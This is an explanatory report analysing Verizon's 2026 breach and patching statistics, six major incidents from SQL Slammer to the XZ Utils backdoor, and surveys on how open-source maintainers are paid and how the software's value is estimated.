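The most prominent recent figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecoms company based on records from almost a hundred contributors. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Attackers began 31% of these breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploitation overtook stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in for the first time in the report's 19 editions.

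The percentages leave out breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse, and they count only the first step that investigators could identify. Stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13%, but about three points of that fall came from a new category for attackers who talk their victims into helping them. Stolen passwords played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches. The analysts also gathered more data than before from large extortion and espionage campaigns. These campaigns often use one flaw against many victims, so some of the rise in exploitation may come from the change in the sample.

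The 31% also does not measure the harm from late patching, because it includes zero-days. The share varies by industry, from 20% in healthcare to 38% in manufacturing, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). A collection of breaches leaves out unpatched machines that nobody attacked and intrusions that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how much an extra week of delay adds to the risk.

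To measure patching, Verizon's analysts used separate scanner records from more than 13,000 organisations, running to the end of 2025, and looked only at flaws in the KEV catalogue, including old ones. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They had fixed another 58% on only some machines and had not fixed the remaining 16% at all, up from 12%. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

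"Fully fixed" means an organisation had patched every affected machine. A company that updates 999 of 1,000 machines counts as only partly done, so the 26% does not mean that three-quarters of machines were unpatched. The 43-day median must also leave out most cases, because a flaw that is still unpatched on any machine has no completion date. Only about a quarter of flaws were fully fixed by the end of the year, so a median covering all of them could not yet be calculated.

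Counting machine by machine gives a much shorter delay. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. The 9-day and 43-day figures can both be right. If a company has 20 machines with the flaw and fixes half of the remaining ones every 9 days, the last one will typically be fixed after about 44 days. An organisation that needed 43 days to fix just half its machines, like the slower one in the earlier exposure example, would be well behind the typical pace in the Qualys data.

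### Whether patching has reached a limit

The same Qualys records show how the patching workload has grown. Each instance in the table is one KEV flaw on one machine. The 2022 percentage and the 2023 and 2024 totals of open instances are calculated from Verizon's other figures.

| Year | Instances | Still open on day 28 | Number still open on day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 45% | 31 million |
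| 2023 | 120.8 million | about 35% | about 42 million |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 27% | about 80 million |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 35% | 184 million |

Organisations closed about 59% more instances within 28 days in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of instances grew by 78%. The number of organisations in the data hardly changed. In Verizon's wider sample, the median organisation had 16 different KEV flaws to patch, up from 11. This supports Verizon's view that the extra load, rather than reduced effort, made the results worse. Some of the growth may reflect scanners covering more machines in each organisation.

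Organisations fixed only 30% to 40% of instances in the first week, regardless of the load, and this share barely changed in four years. Verizon's analysts suggest they may have measured a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that no organisation can beat. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, told IT Brew's *By the numbers* that "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore". He wants organisations to limit what attackers can reach, for example by dividing up their networks. Abbasi goes further and argues that more staff, tools or process changes will not close the gap and that only automated repair will. Qualys sells products for this purpose.

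The table gives reason to doubt that the limit is so firm. Between 2022 and 2024 the load more than quadrupled, yet the share still open on day 28 fell from 45% to 27%. Organisations evidently sped up patching in the later weeks, even if not in the first. The first-week ceiling may also be specific to organisations where people must approve each change and wait for a scheduled time to make it. Programs that updated themselves were already patched faster in the data that Nappa and colleagues collected more than ten years ago.

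None of these measurements starts when the fix is released. Abbasi describes the weekly figures as counting from the day CISA added a flaw to the KEV catalogue, while Verizon's text counts from detection. Either date may come long after the release. If CISA has only just listed an old flaw, a machine patched 9 days later may have gone years without the fix. Some organisations fix flaws before CISA lists them, which happened for 12% of instances in 2025, down from 17% in 2024, although the number of instances fixed early rose from 48.9 million to 63.7 million.

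KEV flaws are also atypical, because US federal agencies and many companies treat them as urgent. Administrators probably take longer to patch ordinary flaws, which make up most of those published.

### The machines that never get the fix

In the 2025 data, the share of open instances levelled off at about 9%, or 47 million instances that nobody seemed likely to fix soon. A median fix time doesn't show this remainder, because half of a company's machines could have the fix within 9 days whether the rest got it a week later or never.

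These leftover machines can account for most of the exposure. Suppose a company never patches 9% of its machines, and every 9 days fixes half of the others that are still unpatched. If attacks start on the day the fix is released and continue for a year, the average machine is exposed for about 45 days, and 33 of those days come from the 9% that are never patched. If attacks start on day 30 instead, the average is about 31 days, and the machines that eventually get the fix account for only about one of those days. Attacks that start a month sooner increase the exposure of the machines that get patched tenfold, but raise the company's total by less than half. Finding and fixing the leftover machines would help more than patching the rest faster.

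The share of machines left unpatched also differs by type of product. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category, an average of more than 50% of affected machines still lacked a fix for a KEV flaw. Development tools had the highest share, followed by the software that runs virtual machines. Tenable supplied data to Verizon and sells tools for managing such flaws.

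Some equipment can no longer get fixes. Between June and October 2025, Verizon's analysts found 45,000 to 50,000 wireless modems on the public internet that their makers no longer supported and whose management pages anyone could reach. Mining companies and utilities often use these hard-to-replace modems to connect remote sites. Attackers use them to hide the origin of attacks on other organisations, an example of the harm to others that August and Tunca modelled.

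Attackers still look for old flaws. Of the 1,526 flaws in the KEV catalogue in February 2026, Verizon had evidence of attacks on 991 in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of the 991 were attacked on 96% of days on average, and 80% of that group had received their CVE numbers before 2024, so administrators had had about two years' notice of most of them.

An administrator who cannot fix everything can use this record to decide which flaws to fix first. Verizon's analysts studied about 1,000 flaws over six years and estimated how likely each was to be attacked again within 30 days. That chance fell by about half after 30 days without attacks, by half again by 90 days, and by half again by about nine months. After a year without attacks, a flaw was about as likely to be attacked as one that had never been exploited. The analysts suggest that a recently attacked flaw may deserve attention before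 one that has been in the catalogue for months without attacks. A limit on how many exploits attackers can keep in use at once would explain the pattern, and the analysts warn that AI could remove that limit.

### What the Verizon report establishes about AI

The breaches in the report all happened before November 2025, and the patching data end a month or two later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The worsening in 2025 therefore came before the strongest AI tools for finding flaws, and the data do not cover how those tools have affected patching.

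Verizon's report includes data from Anthropic on how attackers used earlier models. The data cover 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had penalised for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. The median one had sought help with about 15 attack techniques, mostly well-established ones. Half of the observations involved techniques that at least 55 known hacking tools already used, and under 2.5% involved techniques found in one tool or none. Verizon's analysts concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale, but said this might be out of date by publication.

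Exploiting vulnerabilities accounted for 32% of the AI-assisted cases involving techniques for first getting into a system. IT Brew misreported this as the share of exploit-related break-ins that had AI assistance, which Verizon did not measure. The data cover users' requests to one company's models, whether or not an attack followed or succeeded. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages, accounted for 44%, yet its share of actual breaches has barely changed in years. Heavy use of AI for a technique is therefore weak evidence that the technique has become more successful.

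Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, makes the much stronger claim that attackers are using AI to shrink the time defenders have "from months to mere hours". The report's chapters on patching and on attackers' use of AI contain no measurement of this. According to CPO Magazine, the researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on organisations' inability to keep up with patches than on AI.

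Verizon's analysts expect AI to add to the patching workload, and advise organisations to prepare for a large number of patches. They also want to know whether AI can help developers fix their own code. In the available data, companies with well-organised development took a median of six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in the three categories behind the most widespread KEV flaws, and about 13 months to fix half of those involving faulty input checking.

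The change between 2024 and 2025 gives a rough idea of how more patches could affect the speed of installation. Organisations worked faster in absolute terms but still left a larger share of instances open on day 28. That extra work, however, came from flaws that attackers were known to exploit. If AI mostly uncovers flaws that nobody exploits, administrators who can tell which ones matter could postpone many of the new patches. If attackers exploit more of them, the queue of urgent fixes, which organisations were already failing to keep up with, will grow too.

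## Case reports: major incidents linked to missing fixes or thinly staffed projects

Official inquiries and first-hand accounts can show why a particular hospital or company lacked a fix, and whether the fix would have protected it. Verizon's figures can't show this because they cover thousands of organisations at once. Six incidents come up often in arguments about patching and open source. SQL Slammer, WannaCry and the Equifax breach involved flaws that already had a fix. Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ Utils involved open-source projects that a few people maintained with little or no pay.

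An incident may involve a missing fix or an underfunded project without either having caused the harm. One test is whether the harm would still have happened if users had installed fixes sooner, or if the maintainers had had more money. The dates of the fix and the attack give a first indication.

| Incident | Fix released to users | Attack | Time from fix to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | About 6 months |
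| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |
| Equifax | 7 March 2017 | Scan on 10 March, theft from 13 May 2017 | 3 days to the scan, 67 to the theft |
| Heartbleed | 7 April 2014 | By 8 April 2014 | About a day |
| Log4Shell | 10 December 2021 | 9 December 2021 | About minus 1 day |
| XZ Utils | No fix to install | 24 February 2024, when the attacker released a malicious version | Not applicable |

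### SQL Slammer and WannaCry

The SQL Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server and its smaller edition, MSDE. The security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a fix before the flaw became public. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson et al., 2003) counted about 75,000 infected machines, and the true number was probably higher. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Its copies sent so much traffic that they overloaded networks, though they did not steal or delete anything. The overload caused cash machines to fail, airlines to cancel flights, and emergency call handlers in Bellevue, Washington, to lose the use of their data-entry terminals.

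Within an hour, administrators at many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. That was quick by ordinary standards, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. The only machines that escaped were those that already had the fix or that the worm could not reach. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond to such a worm in time, so defences would have to be automatic.

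So many machines lacked the six-month-old fix partly because other companies had built MSDE into their own products, and many owners did not know they were running it. Log4Shell later caused the same problem with open-source code. Administrators also had to install Microsoft's first fix by copying files by hand. Even Microsoft had not protected all of its own servers, and CNET reported at the time that the worm had spread on the company's internal network.

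WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks people's files and demands payment, and it spread as a worm. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed in March for the versions it still supported.

The best account of why machines lacked that fix concerns England's National Health Service. According to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 were disrupted, in many cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. Five trusts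 had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been worse if a researcher had not found and activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

NHS Digital, the health service's national IT body, had emailed trusts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install the fix. It could not order them to install it, and nobody had a formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

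Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the trusts could have updated them. About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing fixes. Some of these XP systems were inside medical equipment such as MRI scanners, which the trusts could not update themselves. NHS officials told the auditors that the manufacturers' support was often poor. Trusts could protect an ordinary office computer by installing an update, but to protect a scanner they had to disconnect it from the rest of the network, which could mean staff doing some tasks by hand.

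The National Audit Office found that trusts could have avoided WannaCry infection by managing their internet firewalls properly, whether or not they had patched. It also found that patching could go faster in an emergency. By Sunday evening, two days after the attack, 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches. Some may have had them before the attack, but the weekend's work suggests that at least part of the two-month delay occurred because other tasks took priority.

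Faster patching would have prevented most of the harm from both worms. A worm that spreads in minutes or hours does damage in proportion to the share of machines that are unpatched when it starts. WannaCry struck 59 days after the fix, when the prompt organisation in the earlier exposure example would have had about 0.03% of its machines unpatched and the slow one 39%. If it had struck half a day after the fix, the figures would have been 93% and 99%, and prompt patching would have made little difference.

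WannaCry's 59 days are a poor example of how long defenders had when turning patches into exploits was slow, though Xiao and colleagues cite them as one. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote two days after the attack that its makers had used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. The Shadow Brokers had published them in April, a month after the fix, so nobody needed to work out the flaw from Microsoft's patch. Slammer's author did not need to either, because Litchfield had published code demonstrating the flaw. Litchfield later said the worm reused that code. In both cases attackers had a usable exploit, or most of one, for weeks before the outbreak. The delay depended on when someone decided to build a worm, so faster exploit-writing would not necessarily have shortened it.

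### Equifax and a fix that missed one system

In 2017 attackers stole data from Equifax, one of the three large US companies that keep credit records on consumers. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, open-source software for building web applications. Volunteers run Struts under the oversight of the Apache Software Foundation, a US charity that hosts hundreds of open-source projects. The volunteers received a report of the flaw on 14 February and released a fix on 7 March, the day they announced the flaw, according to the foundation's written answers to a congressional committee.

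The US government warned of the flaw on 8 March. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems, found the flaw on a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit reports, and got in with a ready-made exploit. They confirmed that they could run commands but took nothing. On 13 May, in what Equifax described as a separate incident, attackers entered through the same website and extracted data for about 76 days. *Data Protection* (2018), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that at least 145.5 million people were affected. Equifax later raised the figure to about 148 million.

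Equifax had a process for installing fixes, and its staff were applying this one elsewhere in the company. They forwarded the government's warning to their system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the disputes website never got it. A week later they scanned the network for the flaw but missed that website again. The company's average patching speed might have looked respectable, but the harm came from a system that the process had missed, as in Verizon's data on machines that never get a fix.

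Soon after Equifax announced the breach, the Apache Software Foundation blamed it on the company's "failure to install the security updates provided in a timely manner". The foundation had its own reputation to protect, but the dates support its claim. Updating Struts does take more work than a Windows update, because developers have to build the new version into their application and test it. But the Struts team also offered alternatives, such as filtering out suspicious requests, and on 20 March, more than seven weeks before the theft began, it released two plug-ins that fixed the vulnerability without a full upgrade.

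More money for Struts would have changed little. The volunteers had done their part, and although better-paid maintainers might have found this flaw before attackers did, Equifax would still have needed to install the fix on a website it had overlooked. Equifax was, however, a free rider in the economists' sense. The Apache Software Foundation had no corporate contributor agreement with the company and knew of no code from its employees, though it could not rule out individual contributions. The foundation told the committee that only a very small share of the companies using its software give money or staff time.

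Faster patching would have helped. If Equifax had fixed the website before 13 May, the attackers could not have used this flaw to enter that day. But the people who broke in after the scan of 10 March had begun looking three days after the fix came out, so a company that updated within a week, which is quick by Verizon's figures, might already have had an intruder. Installing the fix does not remove intruders who have left themselves another way in.

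Failures other than the missing fix explain why the breach was so large. GAO lists several, based on what Equifax told its auditors. The company had not separated its databases from one another, so the attackers could move beyond the 3 behind the disputes website. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which got them into 48 more. Nothing limited how many database queries they could run, and they ran about 9,000. A device meant to inspect network traffic could not read encrypted messages because its digital certificate had expired. GAO says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months. When an administrator renewed the certificate in July, signs of the intrusion appeared at once.

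The committee's Republican staff called the breach "entirely preventable" and traced it to unclear lines of authority and to old, custom-built systems that had grown more complex as the company expanded. Equifax could probably have kept the theft much smaller by fixing any one of the failures that GAO lists, even if the attackers had still got in through the unpatched website.

### Heartbleed and the missing reviewer

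At the end of 2011 the developers of the OpenSSL encryption library accepted a new feature from an outside contributor, who had left out a check on the length of a message. The one OpenSSL developer who reviewed the code missed the mistake. From March 2012, when the feature was released, anyone could retrieve pieces of a vulnerable server's memory, which might contain passwords or secret keys. Neel Mehta of Google reported the flaw on 1 April 2014, and OpenSSL published a fix six days later.

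Someone used Heartbleed to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency before the agency shut its online services on 8 April, the day after the flaw was disclosed. Nobody knows the total harm, because reading a server's memory in this way left no trace in ordinary logs.

Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances in an essay a few days later. The foundation had received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from contracts, but never as much as $1 million in a year. Only one developer worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six. Large technology companies soon began to pay for work on OpenSSL and other shared code.

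More money could plausibly have prevented Heartbleed. The mistake was simple, and a second reviewer might have seen it. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck tested a version of OpenSSL that still had the flaw, using a free tool that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until it misbehaves. The tool found Heartbleed in about six hours. The flaw was harder to find than this suggests, because Böck knew which part of the program to test, and the tool first appeared in late 2013. But someone paid to test OpenSSL would have had time to try such tools, and the volunteers mostly did not.

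To prevent the incident, the money would have had to pay for the review before March 2012. Once the faulty version was on hundreds of thousands of servers, finding the flaw earlier would have shortened the time attackers had to exploit it secretly, but every operator would still have had to update. Many of OpenSSL's users were rich companies with their own security staff, yet none of them reported the flaw for two years, much as Varian's model of free riding would predict.

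Faster patching would have helped less, and mainly at sites that were still vulnerable weeks later. Many operators updated within two days, which was unusually fast, and the Canadian theft happened before two days had passed.

### Log4Shell: volunteer code and slow uptake

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In July 2013 a member of the public submitted code for a feature that let Log4j look up data held elsewhere, and the team reviewed and accepted it. More than eight years later, it turned out that attackers could use the feature to take over a machine by getting it to record a message they had written.

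The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), for which the Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Apache wanted to fix it quickly and judged an embargo impractical because so many people used the Log4j library. Its developers discussed possible fixes in public from 29 November, added the fix to the source code on 5 December and published a test version the next day without a security warning. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly redacted picture of an exploit on WeChat. Reports of attacks followed on Twitter, and Apache moved the final release up to 10 December.

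The company had analysed the test version in its post, so the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had found the flaw by studying the fix, though it could not confirm this. If so, Log4Shell was an early and expensive example of the danger of the release delay. Attacks began about four days after the fix appeared in the source code and about a day before ordinary users could get the finished update. One company saw the flaw in use earlier, on 1 and 2 December, but thought this was probably somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's proof of concept. The Board found no other evidence of attacks before 9 December.

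The attacks began before the finished release was available, and many administrators took far longer to install it because they did not know where it was needed. Nobody had a list of Log4j's users or of the thousands of software packages that contained it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Researchers drawn by the publicity then found more flaws in the library, and Apache released three more updates before the end of December, so teams that had finished the work had to start again. The Board expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

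Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit Log4Shell, although security researchers were also scanning for the flaw and their traffic was hard to tell from attacks. Criminals used the flaw to install ransomware, and the security company Check Point saw hackers working for governments use it. Yet the Board found that attackers had exploited it less than many experts had predicted, and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The Board could not say how many break-ins there had been, because no authoritative records exist and many organisations had not collected data on them.

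The Board also concluded that an expert who understood the risks of the new feature could have spotted the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers had no resources for such a review. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed it, though an extensive audit might have caught it. Paying the right expert to examine this feature could therefore have prevented Log4Shell. In 2013, however, the feature was one of many changes in one of thousands of libraries, and a funder would have had to pay for a great many reviews to be sure of including this one.

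An audit in 2018 or 2020 would have helped much less than a review before release, because it would mostly have made the work of patching happen earlier instead of preventing it. The Board notes that users would have had to go through the same response if someone had found the flaw at any time before November 2021. This is probably too pessimistic about the first year or two, when fewer products contained the feature, but it holds for most of the period.

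Faster patching would have reduced the long exposure after 10 December, but not in the first days, when organisations needed defences that worked without an update. The Board describes security teams deleting the vulnerable part of the library, taking machines off the network, and blocking outgoing connections from systems that used Log4j.

According to the Board, many people did what they should have done. The finder reported the flaw privately, the maintainers had a process for handling it, and governments published useful advice within days. Attacks still started before the finished fix was available, so for a few days in 2021 Log4Shell met the earlier test for a new problem, with no known help from AI.

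### XZ Utils, an attack on the maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in almost every Linux distribution. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it for years, largely alone. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand it over. Nobody has linked these accounts to real people, and many researchers think they were part of the same operation as Jia Tan. Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that XZ was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

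By early 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the project's releases. The release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its owner take control of many Linux machines through the program administrators use for remote login. On 29 March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, described the backdoor in a post to the oss-security mailing list. He had investigated because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. The main distributions withdrew the malicious versions within days. There are no known victims, and no one has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

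Faster patching would have made things worse, because the update itself contained the backdoor. It had reached test editions and fast-moving distributions such as Debian's testing branch, Fedora's pre-release versions and openSUSE Tumbleweed. People who used older, stable editions were safe because they had not yet received the update. Beattie and colleagues' argument for waiting applies more strongly here than to ordinary faulty patches. If every system had installed the February release overnight, the attacker would have had five weeks to use the backdoor on all of them.

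A distribution can reduce this conflict by sending out security fixes immediately and delaying other new versions. That would have helped here, since the February release was not an urgent security fix. It would not help if an attacker who controlled a project put a backdoor into a genuine fix.

The effect of more money is harder to judge. A paid colleague would have eased the pressure on Collin and reduced his need for a stranger's help. The colleague might also have compared the published release with the public source code, which lacked part of the backdoor. But paying contributors does not establish who they are, and after Jia Tan's more than two years of competent work, a funder might well have chosen to pay the most active contributor. Requiring a second trusted person to approve each release would have been a more direct safeguard, but XZ had no such person, and money could have helped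 provide one.

An attacker willing to spend two years on XZ could also have moved on to another neglected library. Much of the effort went into writing ordinary improvements and emails, which language models can now do cheaply. That may let attackers target many projects this way at once, though no known evidence suggests that the XZ attacker used AI.

### Severe flaws in well-funded software

Rich companies also ship severe flaws, which suggests that lack of money is not the main cause. Microsoft wrote the code that Slammer and WannaCry attacked. In 2014, the year of Heartbleed, Apple and Microsoft both repaired severe flaws in their own encryption software. Apple's flaw came from a single repeated line of code that made its devices skip a check on a website's identity, and it had gone unnoticed for well over a year. Xiao and colleagues used 21 vulnerabilities from January and February 2026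 alone for their tests on Windows, all in the core of the system and all of one kind.

These examples show that money doesn't eliminate severe flaws, though it may still reduce them. Windows contains far more code than OpenSSL, and many more people are paid to look for flaws in it, so a raw count of flaws is a poor measure of how carefully either was written. A fair comparison would need similar programs that have different budgets but have been searched equally hard for flaws.

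A shortage of money did not obviously slow the writing of fixes in these cases. OpenSSL took six days from private report to public release, Log4j took 16 and Struts took 21, all well inside the usual 90-day embargo. The shortage did harm in Heartbleed and Log4Shell because nobody with enough time or expertise examined a new feature before its release, and in XZ because a tired maintainer needed a successor. Paying these projects only to produce fixes faster would not have prevented any of these three incidents.

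Money was not the obvious obstacle for the software's users either. Equifax, a large and profitable company, lacked an accurate record of who was responsible for which system, and the NHS could not check whether trusts had followed its instructions. Fixing these problems would have cost money, but a larger budget for installing updates would not have fixed them by itself.

### How famous cases differ from ordinary ones

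People remember these six incidents because something went badly wrong or nearly did. Nobody investigates a hospital that installed the fix the day before WannaCry, or a maintainer who turned down a plausible stranger's offer to help. Like Verizon's breach records, these cases also leave out organisations that patch late and come to no harm, so they cannot show how risky patching late is.

All 88 NHS trusts that NHS Digital had inspected failed the inspection, but WannaCry locked only 34 trusts in England out of their devices, so at least 54 of the 88 avoided that outcome. Of the 34 trusts locked out, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east. NHS England believes the attack reached these regions earlier in the day, before the researcher activated the kill switch, and does not think their security was worse. Some trusts elsewhere were probably just as vulnerable but escaped because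 the attack would have reached them a few hours later.

Investigators also look much harder at an organisation after a disaster. The House Oversight and Government Reform Committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire. Without the same search at companies that had no breach, we cannot tell whether Equifax was unusually careless or merely unlucky.

The open-source projects were also unusual. OpenSSL had a foundation, and Struts and Log4j belonged to a charity with paid support staff and an established way of handling reports. We can't infer much from their quick fixes about how soon a small library would be fixed if its only maintainer had stopped reading email. A flaw in such a library may go unfixed for months, and if attackers use it against a few small companies, the victims may never learn how the attackers got in.

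Several of these flaws were also unusually easy to exploit. Log4Shell received the maximum severity score of 10, partly because an attacker needed no password and little skill, and one company saw scanning for it surge within two hours of disclosure. Harder flaws required specialists, whom attackers used when the target was valuable enough. In May 2022, CISA warned that attackers had studied updates from the software company VMware and worked out the flaws in its products within 48 hours of the updates' release. Very fast attacks therefore predate today's AI models, but in these cases either the flaw was easy to exploit or the target was valuable. AI could make a bigger difference to ordinary flaws, which attackers used to leave alone because exploiting them took too much skilled work.

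## Surveys and project data: who maintains open-source software, and with what money

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils largely alone and without pay, and surveys suggest that this is common. The best-known surveys come from Tidelift, a company that sells businesses information and assurances about open-source code and pays some of the people who maintain it. Grams's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports that 60% of the more than 400 maintainers surveyed in mid-2024 called themselves unpaid hobbyists. Most of these hobbyists would have liked to be paid, but 16% of all respondents did not want money. Another 24% of respondents earned some of their income from maintenance, and 12% earned most or all of it.

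Unpaid maintainers were also more likely to work alone. Of them, 61% had no co-maintainer, compared with 26% of paid maintainers. Grams says the reason is unclear, because money may attract helpers, or a large project may attract both. Working alone rules out some safeguards, such as having a second person review every change. SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software from tampering, dropped that requirement from version 1.0 because so many projects have only one maintainer.

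Few of the companies that use this code pay its maintainers. According to Tidelift, a quarter of respondents received money through donation programmes such as GitHub Sponsors, and 24% had an employer who made maintenance part of their job. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that only 5% were paid directly by other companies, 3% by open-source foundations and 1% by governments.

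### How far to trust the maintainer surveys

About 30% of the 2024 respondents were Tidelift's own partners, whom it pays, so the 60% figure probably understates how many maintainers are unpaid. In 2021, Tidelift's *Finding 1* put the unpaid share at 46% overall and 57% without the partners. If every partner in 2024 described themselves as paid, about 86% of the other respondents were unpaid. That share is probably lower, since some partners who get a small monthly payment may still have described themselves as unpaid hobbyists. The 2021 question was worded differently, so the change from 46% to 60% does not show that pay got worse.

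Maintainers chose whether to respond, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. Only about 8% of respondents were in Asia, according to *Opinionated summary of Tidelift State of Open Source Maintainer report*. The percentages also don't account for how widely people use each project, so the maintainer of a tiny hobby program counts as much as the maintainer of a library used in thousands of products.

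The figures on quitting need similar care. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 38% had considered it, according to Lippert's *Many open source maintainers quit*. The total of 60% was almost the same as in Tidelift's earlier surveys, and Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports 58% for the previous one. The surveys therefore show steady discontent but no increase in departures. The 22% includes people who quit one project but still maintain another, while people who had left open source altogether were unlikely to answer.

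About half of the respondents in 2024 said they were paid too little, 48% felt unappreciated and 43% said the work added stress to their lives. Pay is not their main motive, however. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects and gets much of its support from technology companies, compares two surveys in *Open source maintainers*. In both, people ranked learning, creative work or making an impact above money. Some maintainers may need a colleague or fewer demands from users more than they need a salary.

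Finding successors may also be getting harder. In Tidelift's surveys, the share of respondents under 26 fell from 25% in 2021 to 10% in 2024, though some of that fall may reflect who answered, since each survey reached different people.

### How much code depends on one or two people

Project records give a better picture of widely used code than surveys do. The Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard have built a census of the open-source packages in companies' products. They combine data from security companies that scan their customers' software, so they count the packages businesses use rather than downloads. In the second census, published in 2022, they found that 136 developers had written more than 80% of the lines of code added to one set of 50 leading packages.

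For the third census, in 2024, the researchers looked at 50 leading projects outside npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. One developer had made more than 80% of the year's changes in 17% of these projects, and one or two developers had done so in 40%. These figures do not show how many people could take over in an emergency, because someone who reviews every change may write very little.

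In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) estimated how many developers would have to leave a project before more than half of its files had nobody who knew them well. The estimate was one or two for 65% of the 133 popular GitHub projects they studied.

Some projects survive losing those people. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) followed 1,932 popular projects in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects*. About 16% had at some point lost all the developers they depended on, and 41% of those found new ones. So roughly one popular project in eleven lost its core developers and found no replacements. Obscure libraries probably do worse, since fewer people know the code well enough to take over.

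A company's risk also depends on how many such projects its software includes. In *Small World with High Risks* (2019), Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. If each of those maintainers had a 1% chance per year of disappearing or losing control of an account, independently of the others, the chance of it happening to at least one of them in a given year would be about 32%. This is Varian's weakest-link problem, although not every such loss would cause a security failure.

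### What the $8.8 trillion estimate measures

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimated that open-source code is worth $8.8 trillion to the companies that use it. The Linux Foundation sponsored the research. Campaigners often quote the estimate when they ask for more funding.

Open-source software usually has no price, so the economists needed an indirect method. They used the second census to identify packages inside companies' products, and data from a firm called BuiltWith to identify those visible on companies' websites. They then estimated how long programmers would need to write each package, using a standard formula based mainly on its size, and multiplied that time by wages. They estimated that writing all the packages once would cost $4.15 billion.

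For the larger figure, they imagined that open source did not exist and that every company had to write its own copy of each package it used:

value to users = sum over all packages of (cost of writing the package × number of companies using it)

A library that cost $100,000 to write and has 2,000 corporate users would therefore add $200 million to the total, which came to $8.8 trillion. Companies were already spending $3.4 trillion on software, so the economists concluded that companies would have to spend about 3.5 times as much without open source.

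*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range from $2.6 trillion, if the hypothetical programmers earn Indian wages, to $13.2 trillion, if they earn American wages. Code in the programming language Go accounts for more than $5 trillion of the central estimate (heise online, *Harvard study*), so the result depends heavily on how well the data capture the use of Go packages. The estimate may also be too low because it leaves out operating systems, as The Decoder's *Study* notes.

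A more basic objection is that companies would not write everything themselves. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, argued that other firms would write the missing software once and sell it to everyone. The economists estimated this alternative in an appendix at $177 million, about one fifty-thousandth of their main result. That looks too low for a market price because it is only about 4% of the cost of writing the code once, so a seller would lose money unless customers kept paying for many years. The realistic saving probably lies between the two estimates, but the method cannot show where.

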